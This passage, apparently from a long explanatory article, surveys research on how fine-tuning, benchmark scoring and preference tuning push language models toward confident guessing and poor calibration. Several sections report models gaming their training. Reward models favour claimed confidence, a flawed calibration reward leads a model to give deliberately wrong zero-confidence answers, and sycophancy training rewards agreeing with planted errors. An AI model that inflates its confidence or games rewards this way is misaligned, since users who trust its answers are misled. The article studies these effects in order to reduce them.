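The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. Longer training reduced accuracy even on the questions the model had known best. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of those questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Across all the mixtures, accuracy fell roughly linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned.

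Developers can avoid most of this harm by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. However, training only on the facts that a model knows best gave lower overall accuracy in the same experiments (40.5%) than training on facts that the model got right only some of the time (43.6%).

Unlike the guesses about Kalai's birthday, these errors concern questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat them as forgetting. They trained open models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts.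 When they left out the unknown facts, there was no such fall.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues varied the names in the new facts. When the invented names resembled real ones, the model forgot some of what it knew. After learning that the fictional Bergadena was in Greece, for example, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random strings of characters, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. These results fit better with new facts interfering with similar ones already in the model than with fine-tuning teaching a general habit of answering without knowledge, which should not depend on the form of the names.

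Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss in accuracy from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the probabilities it gave after its first pass through the known facts. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended 2.6 points below that of the base model, so this kind of forgetting may be fairly modest outside experiments designed to produce it.

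The damage also depends on how the new facts are distributed. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught a model some of these facts before fine-tuning it. When all the fine-tuning facts of one type, such as degree subjects, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did serious damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. The model's attention to the person's name weakened, so its answers depended more on the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored much of that attention and reduced the errors.

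Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that a model never had the knowledge to answer, like the one about Kalai's birthday. The model can still improve its score in fine-tuning by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues predicted that it would then give the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

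They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and changed only the example answers.

| Example answers in fine-tuning | Result as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | No change in how often the model abstained |

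A multiple-choice experiment showed the same pattern. When the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C, the model increasingly chose B or C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was.

The copy with randomly placed abstentions shows that a training set can contain many abstentions and still not teach a model when to abstain. The abstentions have to be paired with questions that the model being trained can't answer, and a dataset written for many models can't match the gaps in each one. The results are compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues, since supervised fine-tuning can both damage what a model knows and shape how it responds to questions it never could answer.

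### How scoring rewards a guess

Most tests give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess might be right, so guessing gives a better expected score however unsure the model is, even if it picks someone's birthday at random.

A penalty for errors changes this, as with the three-point penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and p is the probability of being right, the average score from guessing is:

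p − L × (1 − p)

The expected score from guessing is positive only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). A model that is 60% sure of an answer should therefore guess only if the scoring rule sets L below 1.5.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence at which guessing starts to pay | Average score from guessing when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

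With a three-point penalty, for example, the guess is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model grades answers to real users' requests out of ten. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" might get only three or four because it is unhelpful, while a passable answer with factual errors could get five or six.

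Accuracy scores can therefore hide a large difference in reliability. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first without scoring instructions, and then again, telling the models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
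| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, so its lower accuracy without instructions had come from abstaining. Guessing raised its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56. Roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong, so GPT-5-mini seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

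The main experiment, run in February 2026, tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the same questions for each. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the final answer was "I don't know". The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

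| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard | Score with one-point penalty, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

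Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including a penalty of zero, where the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. In the published version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues report that a higher stated threshold led to more abstentions in all cases but one. The models still did not abstain enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

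They propose putting the scoring rule into the questions of the main tests, because developers pay less attention to separate tests of hallucination. A developer could then adopt a safeguard like this one without losing its place on the leaderboard. Some testers already tell models how errors count, but they do so to encourage guessing. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a revised version of the test with instructions that call it "a guessing game, not a test" and state that wrong answers carry no penalty. This makes accuracy a cleaner measure of what a model knows, but it doesn't show whether the model would abstain without these instructions.

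Ordinary users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model could follow every stated penalty and still guess when a user asks for someone's birthday without mentioning one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and evaluators still need tests without a stated penalty to see what a model does by default.

### Whether test scores made chatbots guess

Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests reward guessing, but they do not show that this reward made any particular chatbot guess. In their OpenAI post, they concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They propose an indirect influence, in which developers use test scores to choose training data, algorithms and versions of a model, and over time these choices favour models that guess. That is plausible, but testing it would require records of such choices, or otherwise identical models developed under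 different scoring rules. The SimpleQA experiment did not test it, because it used finished models.

Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 4% to 59%. Even two models from the same company, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, behaved very differently on SimpleQA. Shared tests may push all developers towards guessing, but they can't explain why some models guess so much less than others. Those differences probably come from how each developer fine-tunes its models.

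Another experiment by Kang and colleagues provides direct evidence that rewards within fine-tuning can produce guessing. They trained models by reinforcement learning to answer questions or abstain. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version but lost no points in the other.

On a four-option question, a random guess under these rules scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. That is better than abstaining when abstaining scores −3, but worse when it scores zero. As questions became less familiar, models that lost points for abstaining made more random guesses, while models that lost nothing by abstaining did so more often. Both versions penalised errors equally, so penalising errors is not enough on its own, and abstaining must also score better than a blind guess.

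Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so it creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in tests. Linxin Song and colleagues reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that this training made models much less likely to decline mathematics problems that had no answer. Adding a modest number of unanswerable problems to the training set, with "I don't know" as the correct response, reversed much of this drop.

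Preference tuning can also reward guessing, even without an answer key, because a reward model may miss a wrong date just as a human labeller might. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. The models tended to score unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in their training were correct, and as false if all of those examples were false. Overly high scores did more harm than overly low ones because they rewarded the chatbot for inventing details.

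### Training models to be accurate and to abstain

The same methods can also reduce fabrication. To limit the damage from inflated scores, Kang and colleagues built reward models designed not to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. Language models trained by reinforcement learning with these reward models wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries than those trained with supervised fine-tuning or standard reward models.

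In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues showed that direct preference optimisation could also make a model more accurate. They generated several answers to each prompt and ranked them for accuracy without human labelling, either by checking their claims against reference texts or by using the model's own confidence. Training the model to prefer the higher-ranked answers reduced factual errors in biographies and answers to medical questions.

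A 2024 paper by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues found that the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning could make a model less accurate. Some of the human-written examples contained facts that were new to the model, and the rewards favoured longer, more detailed answers, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes. For factual prompts, the paper's method, FLAME, used example answers drawn from the model's own knowledge and added a separate reward for accuracy. The effect of preference tuning on fabrication therefore depends heavily on which answers the preference data favour.

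Abstaining at the right moment is different from being more accurate, and it requires some internal signal of what the model knows. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features supported declining to answer and were active by default when someone asked a question. Others, called "known entity" features, responded to familiar people and things and suppressed the default refusal.

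The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activated the known-entity features, and the model answered the question. The invented name Michael Batkin did not activate them, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for Batkin, the model made up an answer about him. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affected whether the model abstained.

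The signal can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Recognising his name had apparently suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. Kalai's birthday may be a similar case, since his name appears on many publications that do not give his date of birth. However, the Anthropic study did not examine DeepSeek-V3.

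## How fine-tuning makes wrong answers sound certain

A guess does less harm when people or software can recognize it as a guess. Readers may notice a hedge, and software can check the probability the model assigned to the answer or whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. Fine-tuning tends to weaken these warning signs, making a model's wrong answers look more like its correct ones.

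### Three kinds of confidence

A tester can measure the probability that a model assigns to its answer, its worded confidence (which here includes any figure it states), and its agreement, the share of repeated answers that mean the same thing. Imaginary figures for the question about Adam Kalai's birthday show how the three can differ.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely date | 4% | 96% |
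| Ten repeated answers | Nine different dates | The same date ten times |
| What the reader sees | "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July." | "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July." |

The reader sees the same sentence in both answers, and the one on the right has no better basis than the one on the left. But a program that checked either the probability or the agreement would flag only the answer on the left.

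A model's answers can also agree in meaning even when each wording has a low probability. For example, a model asked who made the first powered flight might give about a third of its probability to each of "the Wright brothers", "Orville and Wilbur Wright" and "Wilbur and Orville Wright", which all mean the same thing.

### Near-certain errors in base and tuned models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes the probabilities that models assign. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their tuned versions on 22,267 short factual questions. The 12,509 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, include many about obscure people and works. The other 9,758 came from TriviaQA, a collection of questions written by trivia enthusiasts.

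The researchers defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that answers would not score lower just for being long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92 scores √(0.99 × 0.92), or about 0.95. They counted an error as near-certain if it scored at least 0.95. The table gives their counts and the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, calculated from those counts.

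| Model | Near-certain errors, base → tuned | Increase | Near-certain answers that were wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14 times | 4% → 25% | 52% → 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35 times | 3% → 26% | 46% → 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 16 times | 3% → 11% | 55% → 46% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10 times | 3% → 11% | 58% → 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 20 times | 4% → 23% | 51% → 43% |

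If a model is well calibrated, at most 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence or more should be wrong. All five base models met that standard, and none of the tuned ones did. Fine-tuning raised confidence in correct answers too, producing about two to four times as many near-certain ones, but near-certain errors increased by a much larger factor.

The tuned Mistral-7B gave Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99% confidence. Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with equal confidence, though the capital is Regina. Two annotators checked 500 near-certain answers that had been marked wrong and confirmed that 98.6% were false. One exception was "Woodstock" as Churchill's birthplace, which was marked wrong because the answer key listed Blenheim Palace.

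Most of these errors were confusions with something related. Huang and colleagues attributed 44% to close neighbours in the same subject, 32% to the best-known example of a type and 15% to prominent contemporaries. The remaining 9% included invented founding years for universities, which are the clearest fabrications. The Saskatoon error is different because a lot of text links the city with the province.

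The tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate in this test, so some increase in near-certain errors was to be expected. But total errors rose by only 14% to 24%, which cannot explain a tenfold increase in near-certain ones. The exact counts are less reliable, because a breakdown by question set in the same paper conflicts with them. It shows the tuned models as more accurate than the base models, and lists 924 near-certain errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B instead of 1,768. That reduces the model's increase from 35 times, the largest in the main results, to 10 times. Both sets of counts show increases of between 10 and 35 times, so it is fairly safe to say that near-certain errors increased, but the size of the increase for any one model is uncertain.

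An experiment with a different test suggests that fine-tuning worsens calibration even when it improves accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error rose from about 6 points to 19.

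Their largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was affected least. Its calibration error rose from 6 points to 11 in the chat format, while the 8-billion-parameter version's rose from 7 to 17. The larger model also lost less calibration in the Qwen and Gemma families. Today's leading commercial models may therefore be less affected than the small ones Huang and colleagues tested, though size made no such difference between the two Qwen models in their study. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on most commercial models because the companies do not release the base versions.

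### The effect of the chat format

A tuned model normally receives a question in a chat format, with hidden markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Huang and colleagues tested whether this format caused the confidence by giving three tuned models a question without the chat format.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question | Share of the increase that remained |
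|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |

The paper concludes that changes inside the model account for most of the overconfidence, but its own counts do not support this. About half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, and much less in the other two models. The fine-tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base versions, so the format does not explain all of the increase either. The prompts were not perfectly matched, because only the base models saw two worked examples.

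The chat format had less effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that fine-tuning without the chat format added 13.1 points to calibration error, and using the format added another 2.7. The format may matter less for multiple-choice questions because the model only has to pick a letter.

The format also marks an answer as coming from the model or the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. When it appeared as the model's own, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, and ratings on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" were 27 points higher. The gap in percentages ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

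Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating reduced the overconfidence without any retraining. If the models simply deferred to whatever the user proposed, this would have raised their confidence instead. The method helps a developer who wants a usable confidence score, but it doesn't change the original answer.

### Errors that survive repetition

Asking a question again can expose a guess, as it did with the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, but it works less well on near-certain errors. At a moderately random setting, Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that tuned models had got wrong with near-certainty. In Mistral-7B, 68.4% of the errors recurred, and in Qwen3-8B, 72.3% did. The correct answer appeared in at most 7% of the new samples. More randomness lowered the repetition to 44–50%, but the correct answer still appeared only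 about one time in ten.

Among near-certain answers, agreement was therefore almost useless for telling right from wrong. Given a correct and an incorrect answer, it ranked the correct one higher 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Kalai and colleagues tested a two-attempt safeguard and showed that agreement can still be valuable across all questions. The safeguard missed only the errors that the model made twice.

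Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested whether fine-tuning makes answers more alike in general. Liu took ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped the answers by meaning. All ten fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the tuned version. On such questions, agreement can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because all ten answers agree in both cases.

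The effect varied widely between models. Only 5.5% of questions produced a single group in a tuned Llama model, 1.0% in a tuned Mistral-7B and 0.5% in Tülu 3, another tuned Llama. The rate also depends on the grouping method. For the same tuned model, 40% of questions produced a single group under one method and 79% under another. The low rate for Mistral-7B is compatible with the 68.4% from Huang and colleagues, who looked only at questions where the model was already near-certain and wrong.

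In one sequence of models where Liu could separate the stages, the rate rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference tuning. On disputed questions, the same narrowing could remove minority views from a model's answers.

### Where the confidence appears inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral-7B, and normally only the last one produces a prediction. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which turns an earlier layer's output into a prediction as though the model stopped there. The prediction is a raw score, or logit, for every token. The gap between the top two scores sets the odds between those two tokens. A gap of 0.3 means odds of roughly 4 to 3, and a gap of 4 means about 55 to 1.

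For near-certain answers from Mistral-7B, the gap stayed at 0.3 or less through the first 26 layers, then grew past 4 within three layers. The pattern was the same for correct answers, wrong answers, and the base model's few near-certain errors. The researchers had selected only answers that ended in near-certainty, so the late jump may be typical of any such answer and doesn't by itself show what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning more clearly changed how many wrong answers show this jump.

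The correct answer was often still among the candidates. When the model was nearly certain of a wrong answer, the correct answer's first token typically ranked fifth or sixth on the trivia questions and 16th to 42nd on the more obscure Wikidata questions. The model seems to have learned something about the trivia answers but little or nothing about the Wikidata ones.

The model's internal activity also retains some information about which answers are right. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity in Mistral-7B's middle and late layers. When given two near-certain answers, one correct and one incorrect, the classifier scored the correct one higher about 75% to 81% of the time, and ten rounds of preference tuning hardly changed this. This fits with the "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also carry information that an answer's wording may not express.

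Getting a finished model to act on that information is difficult. Huang and colleagues tried five methods that need no retraining, including special instructions and repeated sampling. When required to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, the methods removed at most 8.3% of the near-certain errors. Instructing Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" when unsure removed 75% of these errors, but also about a third of the correct answers. Asking one version of Tülu 3 to review its answers removed nearly all the errors, but also 98% of the correct answers.

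### How preference tuning widens the gap between answers

Tülu 3's developers released the model after each stage of training, so researchers can see what each stage adds. Huang and colleagues put the same 22,267 questions to all four versions. The last column is again derived from their figures.

| Version | Near-certain errors | Near-certain correct answers, as a share of questions | Near-certain answers that were wrong |
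|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the near-certain errors, and preference tuning added the most, 363. In a sequence based on Mistral-7B, these errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after preference tuning. The researchers attribute the fall to longer answers, which contain ordinary words that could easily have been different and so bring the average probability below 95%. Tülu 3's answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so its figures are easier to compare.

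The loss that direct preference optimisation minimises helps explain the increase. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it is:

loss = −ln σ(β × m), where m = ln[p(A) ÷ p₀(A)] − ln[p(B) ÷ p₀(B)]

Here p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the starting model, while σ is the logistic function and β sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. The margin, m, starts at zero and grows as training shifts the odds towards A. The slope of the loss shows how hard training pushes:

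slope = −β × σ(−β × m)

Because σ is always positive, the slope is always negative. Widening the margin therefore reduces the loss, however wide it already is. The table shows how this effect weakens as the margin grows, with β set to 0.1, a common value.

| β × m | Loss | Push, compared with the start | Growth in the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 100% | None |
| 1 | 0.31 | 54% | 22,000 times |
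| 2 | 0.13 | 24% | 485 million times |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4% | 235 quadrillion times |

These odds are for whole answers, which may contain hundreds of tokens, so the shift for each token is much smaller. But the loss has no built-in stopping point. Suppose one answer gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July and the other as 15 June, and the starting model assigns them equal probability. A labeller picks the 3 July answer because it reads better. Training then keeps shifting the odds towards 3 July, and no term in the loss depends on whether either date is true.

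This seems to conflict with the formula for the best solution to preference tuning, in which a one-point lead shifts the odds by a fixed amount. The difference comes from how many judgments the data contains for each pair. If many labellers judged the same pair and 73% chose A, the average loss would be lowest at β × m = 1, and a wider margin would increase it. But a dataset usually records only one choice for each pair. If that choice is A, then A wins 100% of the time in the data, and no finite margin fits that perfectly.

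Huang and colleagues go further and argue that widening the margin drives the probability of the model's top answer towards one. The loss alone does not guarantee this, because a model can also widen the margin by making B less probable. The derivation explains why training can keep widening the margin, but it does not cover the test questions, which were not among the training pairs. Only experiments can show how far the added confidence spreads.

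Their remedy is to put a ceiling, M, on the margin:

loss = −ln σ(min(β × m, M)), where M = M₀ × e^(−γH ÷ ln V)

H measures how widely the starting model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. With M₀ at 3.8 and γ at 1, the ceiling is 3.8 if the starting model puts all its probability on one token and 1.4 if it spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. Once β × m reaches the ceiling, widening the margin no longer reduces the loss, so training stops widening it. This happens at a smaller margin on questions where the starting model was uncertain.

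Huang and colleagues compared the two versions on an already tuned Mistral-7B, training it repeatedly on the same 3,000 preference pairs.

| Passes through the data | Near-certain errors, standard | Near-certain errors, with ceiling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The starting model made 1,615 such errors, and after eight passes with the ceiling it made only 3.5% fewer. The ceiling prevented most of the extra harm from repeated training but removed little of the existing overconfidence. It also protected accuracy, which was 47.6% after eight passes with the ceiling and 43.8% without it. In Qwen3-8B, standard preference tuning did not widen the margins in this way, and the ceiling made little difference.

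### Overconfidence from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses no preference pairs, yet it raised Tülu 3's near-certain errors by another 37%. One possible reason is that a reward for correct answers favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these figures are perfectly calibrated. If it draws its answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it puts all the probability on the more likely answer, it is right 60% of the time, but it is also certain in the 40% of cases where it is wrong.

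Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this kind of change in Qwen3-8B as they trained it on mathematics. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to more than 98%. But across five tests, expected calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.25, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, closer to the model's high confidence.

To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues used a version of the measure that counts only groups of answers with more confidence than accuracy. On this version, the model's score worsened from 0.31 to 0.36. The formula as printed can't produce these values, since a sum over some of the groups can't exceed the sum over all of them, so the rise in average confidence is the more reliable result. The higher accuracy helps someone who acts on every answer, but the model's confidence is less useful for picking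 out the wrong ones.

### Why training favours confident wording

A model can assign an answer a low probability and still state it without hedging. Part of the reason lies in the reward models that stand in for human labellers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by attaching confidence scores to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one version, the two answers were identical except that one carried a high score and the other a low one. The reward models consistently favoured the high score, even when it was attached to an answer that people had rejected. A chatbot trained on such rewards can get higher rewards by claiming greater confidence, without improving its answers.

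*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) analyses wording in datasets of human choices between answers, looking for strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I think". People chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with strengtheners. They chose answers with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with strengtheners. A labeller may reasonably dislike a particular hedge, for instance when the answer is clearly right, but training can discourage useful hedges too.

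A slight dislike of hedging can have a large effect. If 54% of choices favour an unhedged answer over the same answer with a hedge, the Bradley–Terry model gives the unhedged one a lead of 0.16 points. With β at 0.1, optimal preference tuning multiplies the odds of the unhedged answer by about five. In line with this, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained with human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners, whereas base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning did the opposite.

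People are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident but double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant, according to studies cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants could consult ChatGPT while answering questions that tested reasoning and knowledge. More than half did so, and they tended to accept its output without question, even when it was wrong.

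The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that participants in Wharton School research accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time and felt more confident than people working without AI. The 80% figure doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, since people may also trust a chatbot because it is usually right or because checking takes effort.

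Sycophancy could add to overconfidence, because users may prefer to hear their false beliefs confirmed firmly. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested an extreme version of this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for words that express certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference that large would arise by chance 38% of the time if the training had no effect, so the experiment did not demonstrate the collapse in the paper's title.

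Sahoo's experiment also did not rule out a change in how the model words its answers. Part of the reward was for wording, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of the four answer options. The training was also short, and before it began, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts.

### Rewards for calibration

If rewards can make a model overconfident, a different reward might correct it. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer together with a stated confidence, c, between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on both:

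reward for a correct answer = 1 − (1 − c)²

reward for a wrong answer = −c²

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 90% earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. Stating 30% also earns 0.27, while stating 60% earns 0.36, the most possible. If the chance of being right is p, the model does best by stating p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by finding an answer more likely to be right.

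*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) relates Damani's reward to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Each penalty corresponds to a single confidence threshold, whereas Damani's reward is equivalent to an average over all thresholds that gives more weight to the lower ones. The model therefore has to report how likely it is to be right, not just decide whether to answer.

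If the penalty for miscalibration is too large, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest attempt. With the penalty doubled, a model that accurately states its chance p of being right earns an average reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 points on average by trying. It would lose nothing by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

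Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model. With the doubled penalty, its accuracy on the hard questions in a reading test fell to 10%, compared with 21% when the reward depended only on correctness. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it gave almost no correct answers. In some cases, a model trained with a flawed reward answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. With Damani's original reward, accuracy on every set of questions stayed within about 2 points of what it was when only correctness was rewarded.

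Ma and colleagues report a larger downside for Qwen3-8B. The table compares training with Damani's reward to ordinary reinforcement learning with the model asked to state its confidence.

| Mathematics test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, Damani's reward |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |
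| Average | 57.4% | 56.5% |

Expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.14 on average. The drop in accuracy came on the two hardest tests, which have only 30 problems each, so the 7-point drop on AIME 2024 amounts to about two problems. With the ordinary reward, accuracy averaged 60.4% when the model did not have to state its confidence. Having to state its confidence therefore seems to have lowered accuracy more than the calibration reward did. On one set of programming problems, however, accuracy fell from 32% to 27%.

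Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a single reward covers the whole output. If a model is overconfident, a change that makes correct answers more probable also tends to raise its confidence, which calibration training is meant to lower. They instead apply one reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens and another only to the stated confidence. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the confidence target for each attempt combines the share of all eight that were correct with whether that attempt was correct. This method gave an average accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.13.

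Tan and colleagues object that this confidence reward does not guarantee calibration, because it is based on the absolute distance from the target. If the target were one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, a model that was right 70% of the time would earn the most reward by claiming 100% confidence. Using the share of correct attempts as the target reduces the problem, because that share is closer to 70%. Nobody has yet shown that either method works as well for open-ended factual answers as it does for questions with an answer key. Both methods train the model to state an accurate confidence number after its answer, so the answer itself can sound as certain as before if a company leaves that number out of the chat window.

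## What makes a factual question contested, and what a fair answer contains

Informed people defend different answers to a contested question, so there is no neutral standard for marking one correct. A one-sided answer gives one defensible view and omits the others, or omits how much support each has. How much the omission matters depends on why people disagree.

### Five reasons people disagree

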